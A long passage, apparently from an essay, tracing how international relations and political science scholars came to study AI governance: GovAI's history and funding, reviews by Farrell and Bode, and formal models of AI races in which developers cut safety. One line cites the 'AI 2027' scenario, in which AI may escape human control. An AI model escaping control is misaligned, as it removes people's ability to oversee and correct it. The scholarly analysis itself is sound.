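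Garfinkel later earned a doctorate in IR at Oxford. He took up IR after he had started working on AI governance, so his interest in AI seems to have led him to IR, the reverse of the usual account of scholars moving from IR into AI. He admitted that much of the group's work was still about "clarifying the landscape", and said the group wanted to move toward concrete policy recommendations.

### Leaving Oxford

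In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior job. Oxford would not let him hold both positions, and the group could not remain an Oxford research center without him, so it became an independent nonprofit. Its members had already considered this, because a nonprofit would have less paperwork and most of them worked elsewhere. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the split to June 2021, but Garfinkel's review of the year describes a departure that took several months. Garfinkel became acting director, and Dafoe became president.

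The obvious weakness of the arrangement was that GovAI studied how governments should regulate AI companies, and its president now worked for one. In response, GovAI published a conflict-of-interest policy and said it did not take money from private companies.

GovAI no longer depended on FHI when Oxford closed it in April 2024. GovAI first operated under the legal and financial umbrella of another charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it calls 2025 its first full year as an independent organization. In April 2025 it moved its main office from Oxford to London. As of late 2026, GovAI's *Team* page lists Garfinkel as executive director and John Halstead as director of research. Dafoe is now an affiliate and is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind.

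IR was still a large part of the work when the group left Oxford. Garfinkel's review sorts about two dozen publications from 2021 by field, and "Political Science and International Relations" is the largest category, with seven. But Dafoe or Ding was an author of all seven, and at least two, on reputation and on coercion, were general studies of international conflict. Because the group's IR work depended so heavily on Dafoe and Ding, it could shrink quickly when they took other jobs. Dafoe had already gone to DeepMind by the time the group left Oxford, and Ding later became a professor of political science at George Washington University, though he sits on GovAI's board.

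### What GovAI works on now

By the end of 2025 GovAI had 40 full-time staff, 17 of them on its research team. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) groups the team's work under risk management at AI companies, threat modeling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulation, and the governance of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). None of these headings is about relations between states. Judging by titles and summaries, only one of the report's 28 publications is mainly on that subject, a study of how countries might share the benefits of AI. The comparison with 2021 is rough because GovAI sorted the earlier list itself, but the drop is too large to be explained by differences in sorting.

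A December 2025 report by Luca Righetti is more typical. He asked what would happen if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. He estimated that the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Experts who reviewed the report gave similar middle estimates, with a lot of uncertainty. This research on misuse draws far more on biology and forecasting than on theories of war.

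The change was partly deliberate. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* had announced new teams for threat assessment and risk management and more work for US policymakers. Demand probably also mattered. In 2018 researchers could only speculate about advanced AI, but by 2025 companies and governments were asking GovAI for help with safety policies and new laws. A way to tell whether a model is dangerous is more useful to someone drafting a rule for next year than a theory of great-power competition.

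GovAI has kept the structural perspective more than it has kept IR. In 2025 its researchers examined company policies that allow a developer to relax its safeguards when a competitor releases a risky model, and found reasons for concern. Dafoe described the same problem in Boston, but among countries rather than companies.

GovAI's website still lists international governance as one of its four main research questions, and in September 2025 it co-hosted a roundtable on whether Britain could mediate between the United States and China. Trager, one of the IR scholars Dafoe thanked in 2018, is its International Governance Lead. But some of the most substantial work on agreements between states now comes from a separate body, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its report *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how states could check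 that others were keeping an AI agreement. Scholars can still do this kind of work in Oxford, though no longer at GovAI's own offices.

Military questions have also started to return. GovAI planned to study in 2026 how states use AI, including for military purposes, and its recent work covers autonomous drones and the possibility of AI research speeding itself up dramatically. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, GovAI research scholar Steckler (2026) argued that the Pentagon should invest more in testing military AI, partly because carelessly handing lethal decisions to autonomous systems could make it easier for a conflict to start.

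## The case that networks, money and world events did more

The structural perspective got its name only in February 2019, too late to attract the Oxford group's first researchers. The older claim that competition makes AI more dangerous could have attracted them, since Dafoe was making it by 2017. But in the same years he was teaching students, hiring assistants and raising money, while AlphaGo and China's AI plan made headlines. The rival explanation is that this work and these events would have brought in much the same people, whatever Dafoe had said about competition.

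### What came before the name

Political scientists did not invent the claim about competition. Bostrom and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had seen the problem without much help from IR. When Dafoe argued in his agenda that racing makes misaligned AI more likely, he cited a 2013 model of an AI race by Bostrom and two others. In January 2017 Hassabis warned of a race in which "corner-cutting starts happening and safety gets cut", and Dafoe put the quotation on his slides for a machine learning conference later that year.

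Dafoe took the argument to IR scholars in person. In October 2017 he presented his agenda over lunch at Oxford's IR colloquium, according to the University of Oxford's *The Global Politics of the AI Revolution* (2017), and he also lists talks to IR seminars at two University of California campuses. At Yale he taught a seminar called Global Politics of AI. One of his students there wrote *A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), which received an honorable mention in a student essay competition. In the acknowledgments, the student thanks Dafoe for introducing the subject, along with Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and three other people who worked with the Oxford group. A teacher, a seminar and some friends who read a draft had brought a student into the field before the name existed. But an argument would spread in the same way, so the essay fits either explanation.

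AI risk had also been fully translated into IR terms by then. The syllabus that Zwetsloot (2018) compiled in July 2018, seven months before the Lawfare article, has headings for bargaining, signaling, deterrence, the offense-defense balance, arms control and race dynamics, and a graduate student could have used it to plan a dissertation.

In his 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe said he thought interest was growing for the same reasons as in technical AI safety, and that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and AlphaGo had both had an enormous effect. He suggested that social scientists had followed about two years behind AI researchers because they were further from the technology. He also said that getting into the field was partly a matter of "sending an email to someone". He did not credit the argument about competition, which he could have done even though his own article was not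 yet published.

### Who paid

Oxford received money for policy research before Dafoe arrived. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced technology, gave £1 million to FHI and a similar center at Cambridge. The money came from Elon Musk and from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) noted that the grant followed the success of *Superintelligence* and that FHI was looking for policy analysts.

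Open Philanthropy described the dangers of AI as "intentional misuse or catastrophic accidents" in its account of FLI's 2015 grant program. Zwetsloot and Dafoe later found these two categories too narrow. A major funder was therefore willing to pay for research on AI policy before anyone had offered it a third category, structural risk.

Dafoe's own funding began in July 2017 with $299,320 for his research at Yale. According to Good Ventures' *Yale University* (2017), it paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences, among other things. Open Philanthropy then recommended £323,646, about $430,000, for the same research at Oxford. In July 2018 FLI awarded Dafoe another $276,000 of Musk's money, which tied for the largest of the ten grants listed in Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018). GovAI also reported a $250,000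 grant, shared with Zhang, from the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund.

The largest award went to FHI as a whole, and the governance group received only part of it. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) called it the biggest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the £13.3 million was a maximum spread over three years, some of it depended on successful hiring, and it also covered biosecurity, a training program and research on humanity's long-term prospects. Open Philanthropy guessed in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* that less than 35% of the award had supported AI governance, which would be at most about £4.7 million.

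These records show who offered money, when, and for what, but they are much weaker evidence of why anyone took it. Dafoe's interest in AI came long before his first grant. Grants usually go to people who have already shown interest, so the order of events alone doesn't show whether a funder created a field or found people already entering it. Open Philanthropy says it funds useful work whether or not the recipient cares about "transformative AI", its term for AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A scholar who accepted its money may have shared its worries, or may just have wanted to finish a project on something else.

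The case that money made the group bigger is stronger. The 2017 grant created two jobs, and part of the 2018 award was explicitly for hiring. In its report on 2018, GovAI said it was receiving many applications from around the world and trying to expand its capacity to hire. If so, a lack of posts limited the group's size more than a lack of interested people did.

Framing may also have influenced the funders. When Open Philanthropy wrote about its 2015 grant, it discussed only misuse and accidents. By 2017 it was funding research on the global politics of AI, and by 2020 it wanted governments to get better advice on issues that included great-power competition. It also described its priorities as overlapping with Dafoe's. Dafoe may have persuaded it, although the published records don't show that he did. If so, his argument helped draw scholars into the field indirectly, by attracting funding.

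The later grants went further into national security. Open Philanthropy lists 22 grants up to 2020 that it thought went more than 90% to AI governance, 14 of them made in 2020. The recipients that year included Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation and several Washington think tanks. The 2019 article came out before these grants and could have influenced them, but Open Philanthropy says its spending varies with staff time and available opportunities, and it had already funded work at two of those think tanks by 2018.

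By 2025 similar money was reaching some of the best-known scholars in IR. That September the research organization RAND published *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection it had commissioned with a center at the University of Pennsylvania. One of the contributors is James Fearon, whose work on bargaining and war Dafoe's field had been borrowing for years. RAND names eight donors to the initiative behind the collection, among them Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and says that donors have no influence on its findings.

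The contents make that believable. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race might make the world more stable, while Miles Brundage argues that unrestrained competition invites disaster. But a commission does decide the topic. Fearon might have written about AGI in 2025 without an invitation, but the list of donors can't show whether he would have.

### The scholars who came through weapons

Some security scholars came to AI largely independently of Oxford. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, was writing about swarms of military drones in 2014, two years before AlphaGo's victory. The first grant for his work on Open Philanthropy's list is from 2020.

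Heather Roff was a professor at the University of Denver when she won $136,918 in FLI's 2015 round of grants. Governments were then discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted to know which ones already existed. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Heather Roff* that Roff compiled a database of 284 systems from five major arms exporters and coded each for about 20 abilities, such as navigation and target identification. Many "smart" weapons could move and find targets by themselves, but few if any could set goals or make plans.

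Roff's route was partly tied to AI safety money, since Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for FLI's grants. But her question came from diplomacy and the law of war. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* explains that FLI's open letter of January 2015 had listed human control of autonomous weapons among its research priorities. Roff worked with Article 36, a campaign group, to define what such control would require. Her main concern was the moral duty of the commander who orders an attack, which is a matter of agency more than structure.

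Roff later left academia for an AI company. In a farewell post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, she urged her colleagues to think about what AI would mean for deterrence, war and power. Her first argument, though, was a warning that machine learning could take over much of their own research, and she recommended that they teach themselves algorithms.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asked who would gain power from AI. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) considers how easily armies could adapt commercial AI. If adapting it proved harder than many expected, countries that moved first, such as China and the United States, would gain more, and those that failed to adapt would lose more. IR scholars have asked such questions about many earlier weapons, and Horowitz did not need a new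 theory of AI risk to ask them about AI.

The *Journal of Strategic Studies* published work by both groups in a September 2019 special issue on emerging technologies. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) appeared beside Horowitz's article on autonomous weapons. The other authors were also security scholars: Heather Williams wrote on hypersonic missiles, Tristan Volpe on 3D printing, Jacquelyn Schneider on vulnerable computer networks and Caitlin Talmadge on escalation in the Cold War.

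The issue came out seven months after the Lawfare article, but Garfinkel and Dafoe had a manuscript in 2018. They cite three of Scharre's works, and their funding came from the European Research Council, a public body. In this case, the Oxford researchers joined a discussion IR scholars were already having about new weapons.

This discussion was also more skeptical than the one in Oxford. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, praises the authors for starting from established theories of technology and war, and for disputing the view that new technologies are bound to be destabilizing. The editors of the issue argued that very few technologies have ever transformed international conflict. A scholar could therefore work on AI with this group without believing that it was an extreme risk, or even an unusual one.

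### China's plan and the American response

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The plan gave scholars of Chinese politics and great-power rivalry a reason to study AI that did not depend on a theory of risk. Jeffrey Ding's report on China's ambitions followed in 2018, and GovAI says that dozens of outlets cited it and that Ding was soon lecturing to policy circles in Washington. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme* (2023) lists China as one of four subjects in a project the institute funded in 2018, along with relations between governments and AI companies, ways to verify agreements, and the properties of AI that matter most to states.

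The American response created more demand. The Pentagon set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, and two GovAI researchers wrote about it for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Zwetsloot, Ding and Helen Toner warned in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a contest that only one country could win. President Trump signed an executive order on American leadership in AI in February 2019, the same month the *Lawfare* article appeared. Even if interest among IR scholars rose after that month, it would be hard to tell how much the article contributed.

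But China's plan cannot explain how the Oxford group began. Dafoe finished the first draft of his agenda the month the plan came out, and his first grant dates from that month too.

### Checking the dates

The explanations make different predictions about who should have come, when and from where.

| Explanation | Who should come | When | From where |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "structural" | IR scholars new to AI | After February 2019 | Anywhere people read the article |
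| The older claim about competition | Students of war, arms races and agreements | From about 2017 | Places where someone was making the argument |
| Networks | Students and friends of people already involved | Soon after they met | Yale, Oxford and effective altruism |
| Money | People who could fill the new posts | Soon after each grant | Institutions that won grants |
| World events | Scholars of technology, weapons or China | Soon after each event | Many places at once |

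The name doesn't explain why the first scholars arrived, though it may have helped draw later ones. The networks explanation fits the Oxford group best, because Zwetsloot, Zhang and the prize-winning student all came through Yale. It doesn't fit Scharre or Horowitz, and Roff had her grant before Dafoe started his group. Scharre and Roff were already at work before AlphaGo and China's plan, so the events that mattered for them were probably the spread of military drones and the talks at the United Nations. Money fits the Oxford group's growth between 2017 and 2018 better than it fits Dafoe's decision to start the group.

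The older claim about competition is the hardest to test because Dafoe was both making the argument and building the network, so the two explanations predict almost the same people, dates and places. The best evidence for the claim comes from 2015, when FHI already had a bestselling book, Musk's money and vacancies for policy analysts. If publicity and funding had been enough, a group of IR scholars might have formed there that year. Instead Dafoe, a scholar of war, started one at Yale in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaGo's victory came in between and the 2015 grants paid for Roff's project. Still, it suggests that the money had limited effect on IR until someone from the discipline got involved, but Dafoe brought his contacts as well as his argument.

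## The case that political science mostly stayed away

In 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that most social scientists outside economics had been slow to pay attention to AI. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, made much the same complaint about his own discipline in *AI as Governance* (2025). He wrote that political scientists had "remarkably little to say" about AI, that they trailed computer scientists, sociologists, economists and others, and that they needed to hurry up if they wanted to join the conversation. If he is right, the structural framing may have won over a small circle while leaving most of the discipline unchanged.

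Farrell backs this up with a list of gaps. Political scientists write a great deal about bureaucracy, but hardly anyone had systematically compared the decisions of officials with those of AI systems. Computer scientists and philosophers had done most of the research on biased algorithms. Political scientists had vigorously debated whether social media harms democracy, but they left scholars of communication and information to study how platforms moderate their users.

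Farrell's assessment, published in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, is a well-read specialist's opinion and does not rest on a count of articles. The same journal had published a review of global AI governance the year before. Farrell also says he had no room for international politics, and he gives it a single citation. The structural framing was most likely to draw scholars of war and international institutions, so his article is weaker evidence that the framing failed than it first appears. An argument about nuclear crises was also unlikely to bring many scholars of domestic politics to AI.

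### Two obstacles

Farrell tentatively suggests that two things put political scientists off. One is that AI is technically hard. Some of them study its side effects, but few look at how the systems work, which seems like a job for computer scientists. Someone who wants to know how AI will change a welfare office, for example, has to understand that the system sorts people into categories learned from past cases and may misclassify a new kind of case with high confidence. A human caseworker, by contrast, can adjust the categories on the spot.

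The other obstacle is that public debate has centered on whether machines will match, overtake or replace the individual human mind. The name "artificial intelligence" invites this comparison. A scholar of parties or bureaucracies has no special knowledge of minds, and might reasonably conclude that the subject is for other fields to study.

The structural framing should have removed both obstacles. Dafoe was telling people in 2018 that they could study surveillance or nuclear stability without taking a position on superintelligence. If the same obstacles still put most political scientists off in 2025, his advice had not spread widely. Farrell's list of more than a hundred references also suggests this, since it includes neither Dafoe nor Bostrom. But Farrell's article is about markets and bureaucracies, so it may have left them out because its subject was different.

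Farrell offers no direct evidence for either reason, and the discipline's enthusiasm for AI as a research tool counts somewhat against the first. *Generative Language Models in Political Science Research* (2026) reports that this use has "dramatically increased". Still, a researcher who uses a model to sort thousands of speeches needs to know less about it than one who studies how it affects a government agency. Part of the silence may also have been delay, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022 and academic research often takes years to publish.

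### AI beside markets, bureaucracy and democracy

Farrell wants political scientists to stop comparing AI with minds and compare it with institutions. He borrows an idea from Herbert Simon, who worked in political science, economics and computer science. People can process only a little information, and the world is very complicated, so they rely on large systems that simplify it for them. When a harvest fails, for example, the price of wheat rises, and a baker on another continent uses less flour without ever hearing about the weather. Farrell calls systems of this kind governance, and he sets large AI models beside three older ones:

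| System | What it simplifies | How | What people do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Knowledge about production | Prices | Buy, sell and compete |
| Bureaucracy | Knowledge about society | Official categories | Make decisions and rules |
| Democracy | What citizens know and want | Forming a public that can make itself heard | Steer the government |
| Large AI models | Huge collections of text, images and video | Neural networks | Reproduce and remix culture automatically |

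On this view, AI is mainly a technology of governance, which changes how the three older systems work. Amazon uses it to hire and fire self-employed delivery drivers. Farrell cites research on China suggesting that AI surveillance is bad at warning a dictatorship of unrest unless it has other sources of data. People who fear the government hide what they think, so the system learns from misleading data, and a ruler who trusted it could become less able to see trouble coming.

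Farrell's second suggestion, that AI may itself become a form of governance, is more speculative. A language model summarizes an enormous body of writing in a form that people can query and recombine, as when someone asks for the plot of *Hamlet* in the style of a chemistry textbook. Farrell thinks that if people come to rely on such models for much of what they read and write, the models could be as important as markets and bureaucracies in coordinating a society.

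One of his examples is close to a collective action problem. Organizations ask people for personal statements, performance reviews and peer reviews, and language models are very good at writing all of these. Each person who uses a model saves time, but if everyone does, editors learn less from peer review, and both knowledge and trust suffer. One reviewer who writes her own reports cannot prevent this, so the example meets the strict test for a structural risk, though it is far from a catastrophe.

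Dafoe and Farrell both look at institutions and incentives, but they disagree about the stakes. In his 2022 chapter, Dafoe wrote that competition between great powers can create "extreme—even existential—risks", and that avoiding the worst of them might take global institutions unlike any in history. Farrell calls the social changes AI is likely to bring "aftershocks rather than the quake itself", and expects them to be smaller than those of industrialization.

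Farrell explained his position in a lecture to Italian political scientists, published as *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025). He rejected *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development within a few years and may escape human control. He was more sympathetic to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, but he thought they had few specific arguments about its social consequences. He thought social scientists ought to supply those arguments but weren't "anywhere near ready to do the job". With the statistician Cosma Shalizi, he has since developed the comparison with older institutions further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*.

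Farrell acknowledged in the lecture that anyone convinced by *AI 2027* would regard the social shocks he had in mind as "irrelevant froth". So people who agree that political science has neglected AI may mean different things. Someone who fears extinction would think the discipline was still neglecting the main problem even if it took all of Farrell's advice.

Farrell also thinks much of the debate about machine minds is mistaken. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) called the talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". That claim has become harder to defend as people give models whole tasks to carry out on their own. Farrell's research program doesn't need such a strong claim, because one can study how AI affects a bureaucracy without deciding whether the AI is an agent.

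### International relations started with weapons

IR, which Farrell left out, had paid more attention. Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, reviewed IR scholarship on AI in *AI Technologies and International Relations* (Bode 2024) and found that this work had a "longer-than-expected trajectory". She traces the first interest to the early 2000s, when scholars looked mainly at military technology such as autonomous weapons, and describes steady growth in the 2010s and a surge in the 2020s. However, the earliest study of AI in her notes is a 2016 article on strategy by Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne. Most of the work she discusses is therefore no older than the Oxford group.

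She sorts the literature into four themes:

- Work on the balance of power asks what happens if one country leads in AI, and whether rivalry over it will make relations between great powers less stable. Some specialists in military innovation doubt that AI will change much.
- Work on governance asks how to regulate AI and why governments have agreed mostly on vague principles. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, recommends that AI systems pose no "unreasonable" safety risks, which leaves open what a reasonable one would be.
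- Work on disinformation examines campaigns by Russia and others, and how cheap, realistic fake videos could help them.
- Work on ethics asks which tasks people may hand over to machines, especially in war.

The first theme is closest to the structural perspective, and Bode connects it to Jervis's security dilemma. She finds that scholars of strategy mostly add AI to concepts they already had and see little need for new ones. In a companion piece in the same issue, *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*, Burton also calls realist IR theory "a useful starting point". Dafoe was evidently right that AI would fit the existing vocabulary of IR.

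But there is little sign that these scholars learned this from Dafoe. Bode refers to him once, in a footnote that lists his 2018 research agenda among works summarizing and classifying governance initiatives. Her notes cite Horowitz, Scharre and Roff, who came to AI through weapons, but not Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. Her four themes do not include loss of control or human extinction. A short review reflects its author's interests, and Bode has worked a lot on autonomous weapons, so another reviewer might have given the Oxford group more space. Neither Bode nor Farrell gives figures, so their reviews don't show how large this literature is compared with the rest of political science.

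Bode also describes three newer lines of research. Some scholars question the idea of an AI arms race, and others study technology companies and the Global South as well as the great powers. A third group draws on science and technology studies, the field Dafoe left at Cornell, to rethink what technology is. These scholars reject both technological determinism and the view that technology is a neutral tool, and study how politics and society shape it. The structural perspective does this in part, so its proponents may have more in common with these scholars than Dafoe had with his old department. The two groups seem to have developed their views separately.

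### The discipline's own report

In the fall of 2025 the American Political Science Association created a task force on AI, co-chaired by Taeku Lee, Nathaniel Persily and Joshua Tucker. APSA (2026) says the task force aims to lay a foundation for empirical study of how AI affects politics and governance. The task force released draft chapters of its book in May 2026, well before the finished version. Persily explained in Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) that the subject was changing too fast to wait.

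*Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, the report edited by Persily and Tucker (2026), has twelve chapters by close to 60 scholars. They cover elections, public opinion, online information, public administration, the labor market, race and gender, national security, political theory, research methods and teaching. The teaching chapter deals with practical matters such as redesigning assignments and the unreliability of AI-writing detectors. Most of these subjects would suit a report on almost any technology that affects public life.

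*Introduction* (2026), the opening chapter, names four themes that recur across the report:

- A small number of AI companies have unprecedented power.
- Researchers cannot see how models produce their outputs, or reliably reproduce them.
- AI systems are biased.
- Nobody agrees on the benchmarks for evaluating them.

The first is a structural concern that Dafoe had raised in 2018. The second and fourth are partly about what counts as good research, which is natural for a professional association whose members use these models in their own work.

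Catastrophic risk seems to get little attention. It is not one of the four themes, and Persily and Tucker's summary of the dangers lists the integrity of information, surveillance, democratic accountability and concentrated power. The abstract of *AI and Political Theory* (2026) covers justice, democracy and rights, including possible rights for AI systems, but doesn't mention humans losing control of AI. Some chapters may discuss extreme risks at length, but editors who thought such risks central would probably have included them in the summary.

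The closest match to the Oxford group's interests is *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology and lists "security dilemma" as a keyword. It argues that rivalry increasingly depends on control of chips, data centers and industrial capacity. It also argues that governance is moving away from traditional arms control toward export controls, standards and voluntary commitments, because states find it hard to measure or verify each other's AI capabilities. Nearly all of these themes also appear in Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

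The report's origins suggest that some political scientists came to AI by studying social media. Persily and Tucker had edited a book on social media and democracy in 2020, and Tucker said that studying social media had helped prepare them for AI. Such scholars already knew about platforms, elections and misinformation, and did not need a theory about arms races. The timing also weakens the case for crediting the 2019 article, since the task force began almost three years after ChatGPT had made AI hard to ignore. Persily describes political science in 2026 as a field that "begins to grapple" with AI.

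Some senior IR scholars have gone further toward the Oxford group's concerns, including contributors to the 2025 collection on AGI from RAND and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania center that Horowitz directs. Horowitz, who is not new to the field, also wrote about AI and strategic stability for a recent special issue, which he discussed on Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026).

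## Whether competition makes AI developers neglect safety

Much of the structural perspective depends on the claim that a race can make AI less safe even when every racer would prefer to be careful. Dafoe argued this in Boston in 2017, and at least one leading developer has said something similar. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's charter expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

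Competition could make AI developers neglect safety because testing takes time, and a developer that stops to test may lose to one that does not. Its caution then protects nobody, because people use the rival's untested system. So one developer cuts testing to get ahead, and the others do the same. Their relative positions end up about the same, but all their systems are more dangerous. Several researchers have built formal models of this argument, which are useful mainly for showing when it fails.

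### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

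A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete, with *e* and *μ* both equal to 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.54 even after accounting for the extra risk of disaster. Its rival's payoff falls to about 0.41. The rival can recover by cutting safety too, and both keep cutting until the added risk of disaster from another cut would cancel out the added chance of winning.

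Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. If the team wins, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams, the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Here both teams settle on *s* = 0.5 and can expect 0.25 each, half of what they would have had if both had been careful, as in a prisoner's dilemma where each player chooses how much to cheat.

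Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of skill (*μ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

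Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger. A wider range of skill does too, because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The three authors were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, as does a leader to hurry when it can see a rival just behind.

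The score *c* − *s* assumes that precautions slow a team down, so the model cannot be used as evidence that they do. The model also leaves out luck and the option of waiting until the technology is better understood, both of which political scientists later studied.

### Adding luck and time

Robert Trager, the IR scholar at GovAI, helped write both of the main revisions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the basic setup but let the weaker side win sometimes. They used a contest success function, a formula that relates what each side puts into a contest to its chance of winning. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

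e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 55% chance if *m* is 2, a 73% chance if it is 10 and a 98% chance if it is 40. As *m* grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the 2013 model.

Races are usually safer when *m* is low, since a state has little reason to neglect safety if doing so hardly improves its chances. Luck also changes the finding about information. Rivals that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but both cut safety sharply if they are close. In the main example, openness is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above. The advice to keep rivals from learning each other's capabilities therefore applies mostly to the last stage of a race, when everybody knows what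 remains to be done.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with a historical example. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This is a good example of a state acting on a false belief that it was behind, but it offers little evidence of how much safety the Americans gave up to build quickly.

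The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, physicists in rival countries were still publishing their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the Americans became more secretive and spent far more to move faster. They went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues had a lingering fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's view that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear Germany would lose. If Ellsberg is right, the race with Germany explains only some of the risk-taking.

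*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), extends the analysis to competition over repeated rounds. In each round, two states decide whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it can build or a weaker version that it understands well. A state that falls behind may later catch up, and a disaster hurts both states.

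One result is that safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example, enmity is low and the weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If the risk from the most powerful version is below about 17%, both states always deploy that version. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above about 20%, the leader waits too, and both use the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. Reducing the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, even if the two states settled on the safest course open to them. Once the risk is low enough that both always deploy, further reductions make a disaster less likely. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets visitors explore the same question.

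Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. They compare the racers to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, and those level with the leader may fear being caught cheating. The runner most tempted to cheat is slightly behind and can still win, but only by cheating. A state in that position neglects safety if it badly wants to win and its weaker technology has a decent chance of working, and it would be more careful if it caught up. When enmity is lower, or the state that is behind has little hope of winning, the close race is more dangerous.

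Together, these models are a poor guide to whether to help a laggard catch up. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model to decide this, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. That suggestion has stronger support, because less enmity never increases the danger in any of the three models.

### Must the harm fall on outsiders?

All three models assume that making AI safer reduces a developer's chance of winning. One reader questioned this in the comments on Dafoe's 2020 essay on the field, noting that people who buy cars and baby products often pay extra for safety and that manufacturers advertise it. The reader agreed that competition would probably make AI less safe, but thought the real cause was externalities, meaning harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The reader argued that AI safety would not be a big problem if AGI threatened only its developers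 and their customers.

Another reader brought up seat belts, which carmakers took decades to include as standard. The critic replied that buyers had not wanted them, since only 2% of Ford's customers paid $27 for the option. That supports the view that companies supply the safety people will pay for, but it also suggests that people may not pay for much.

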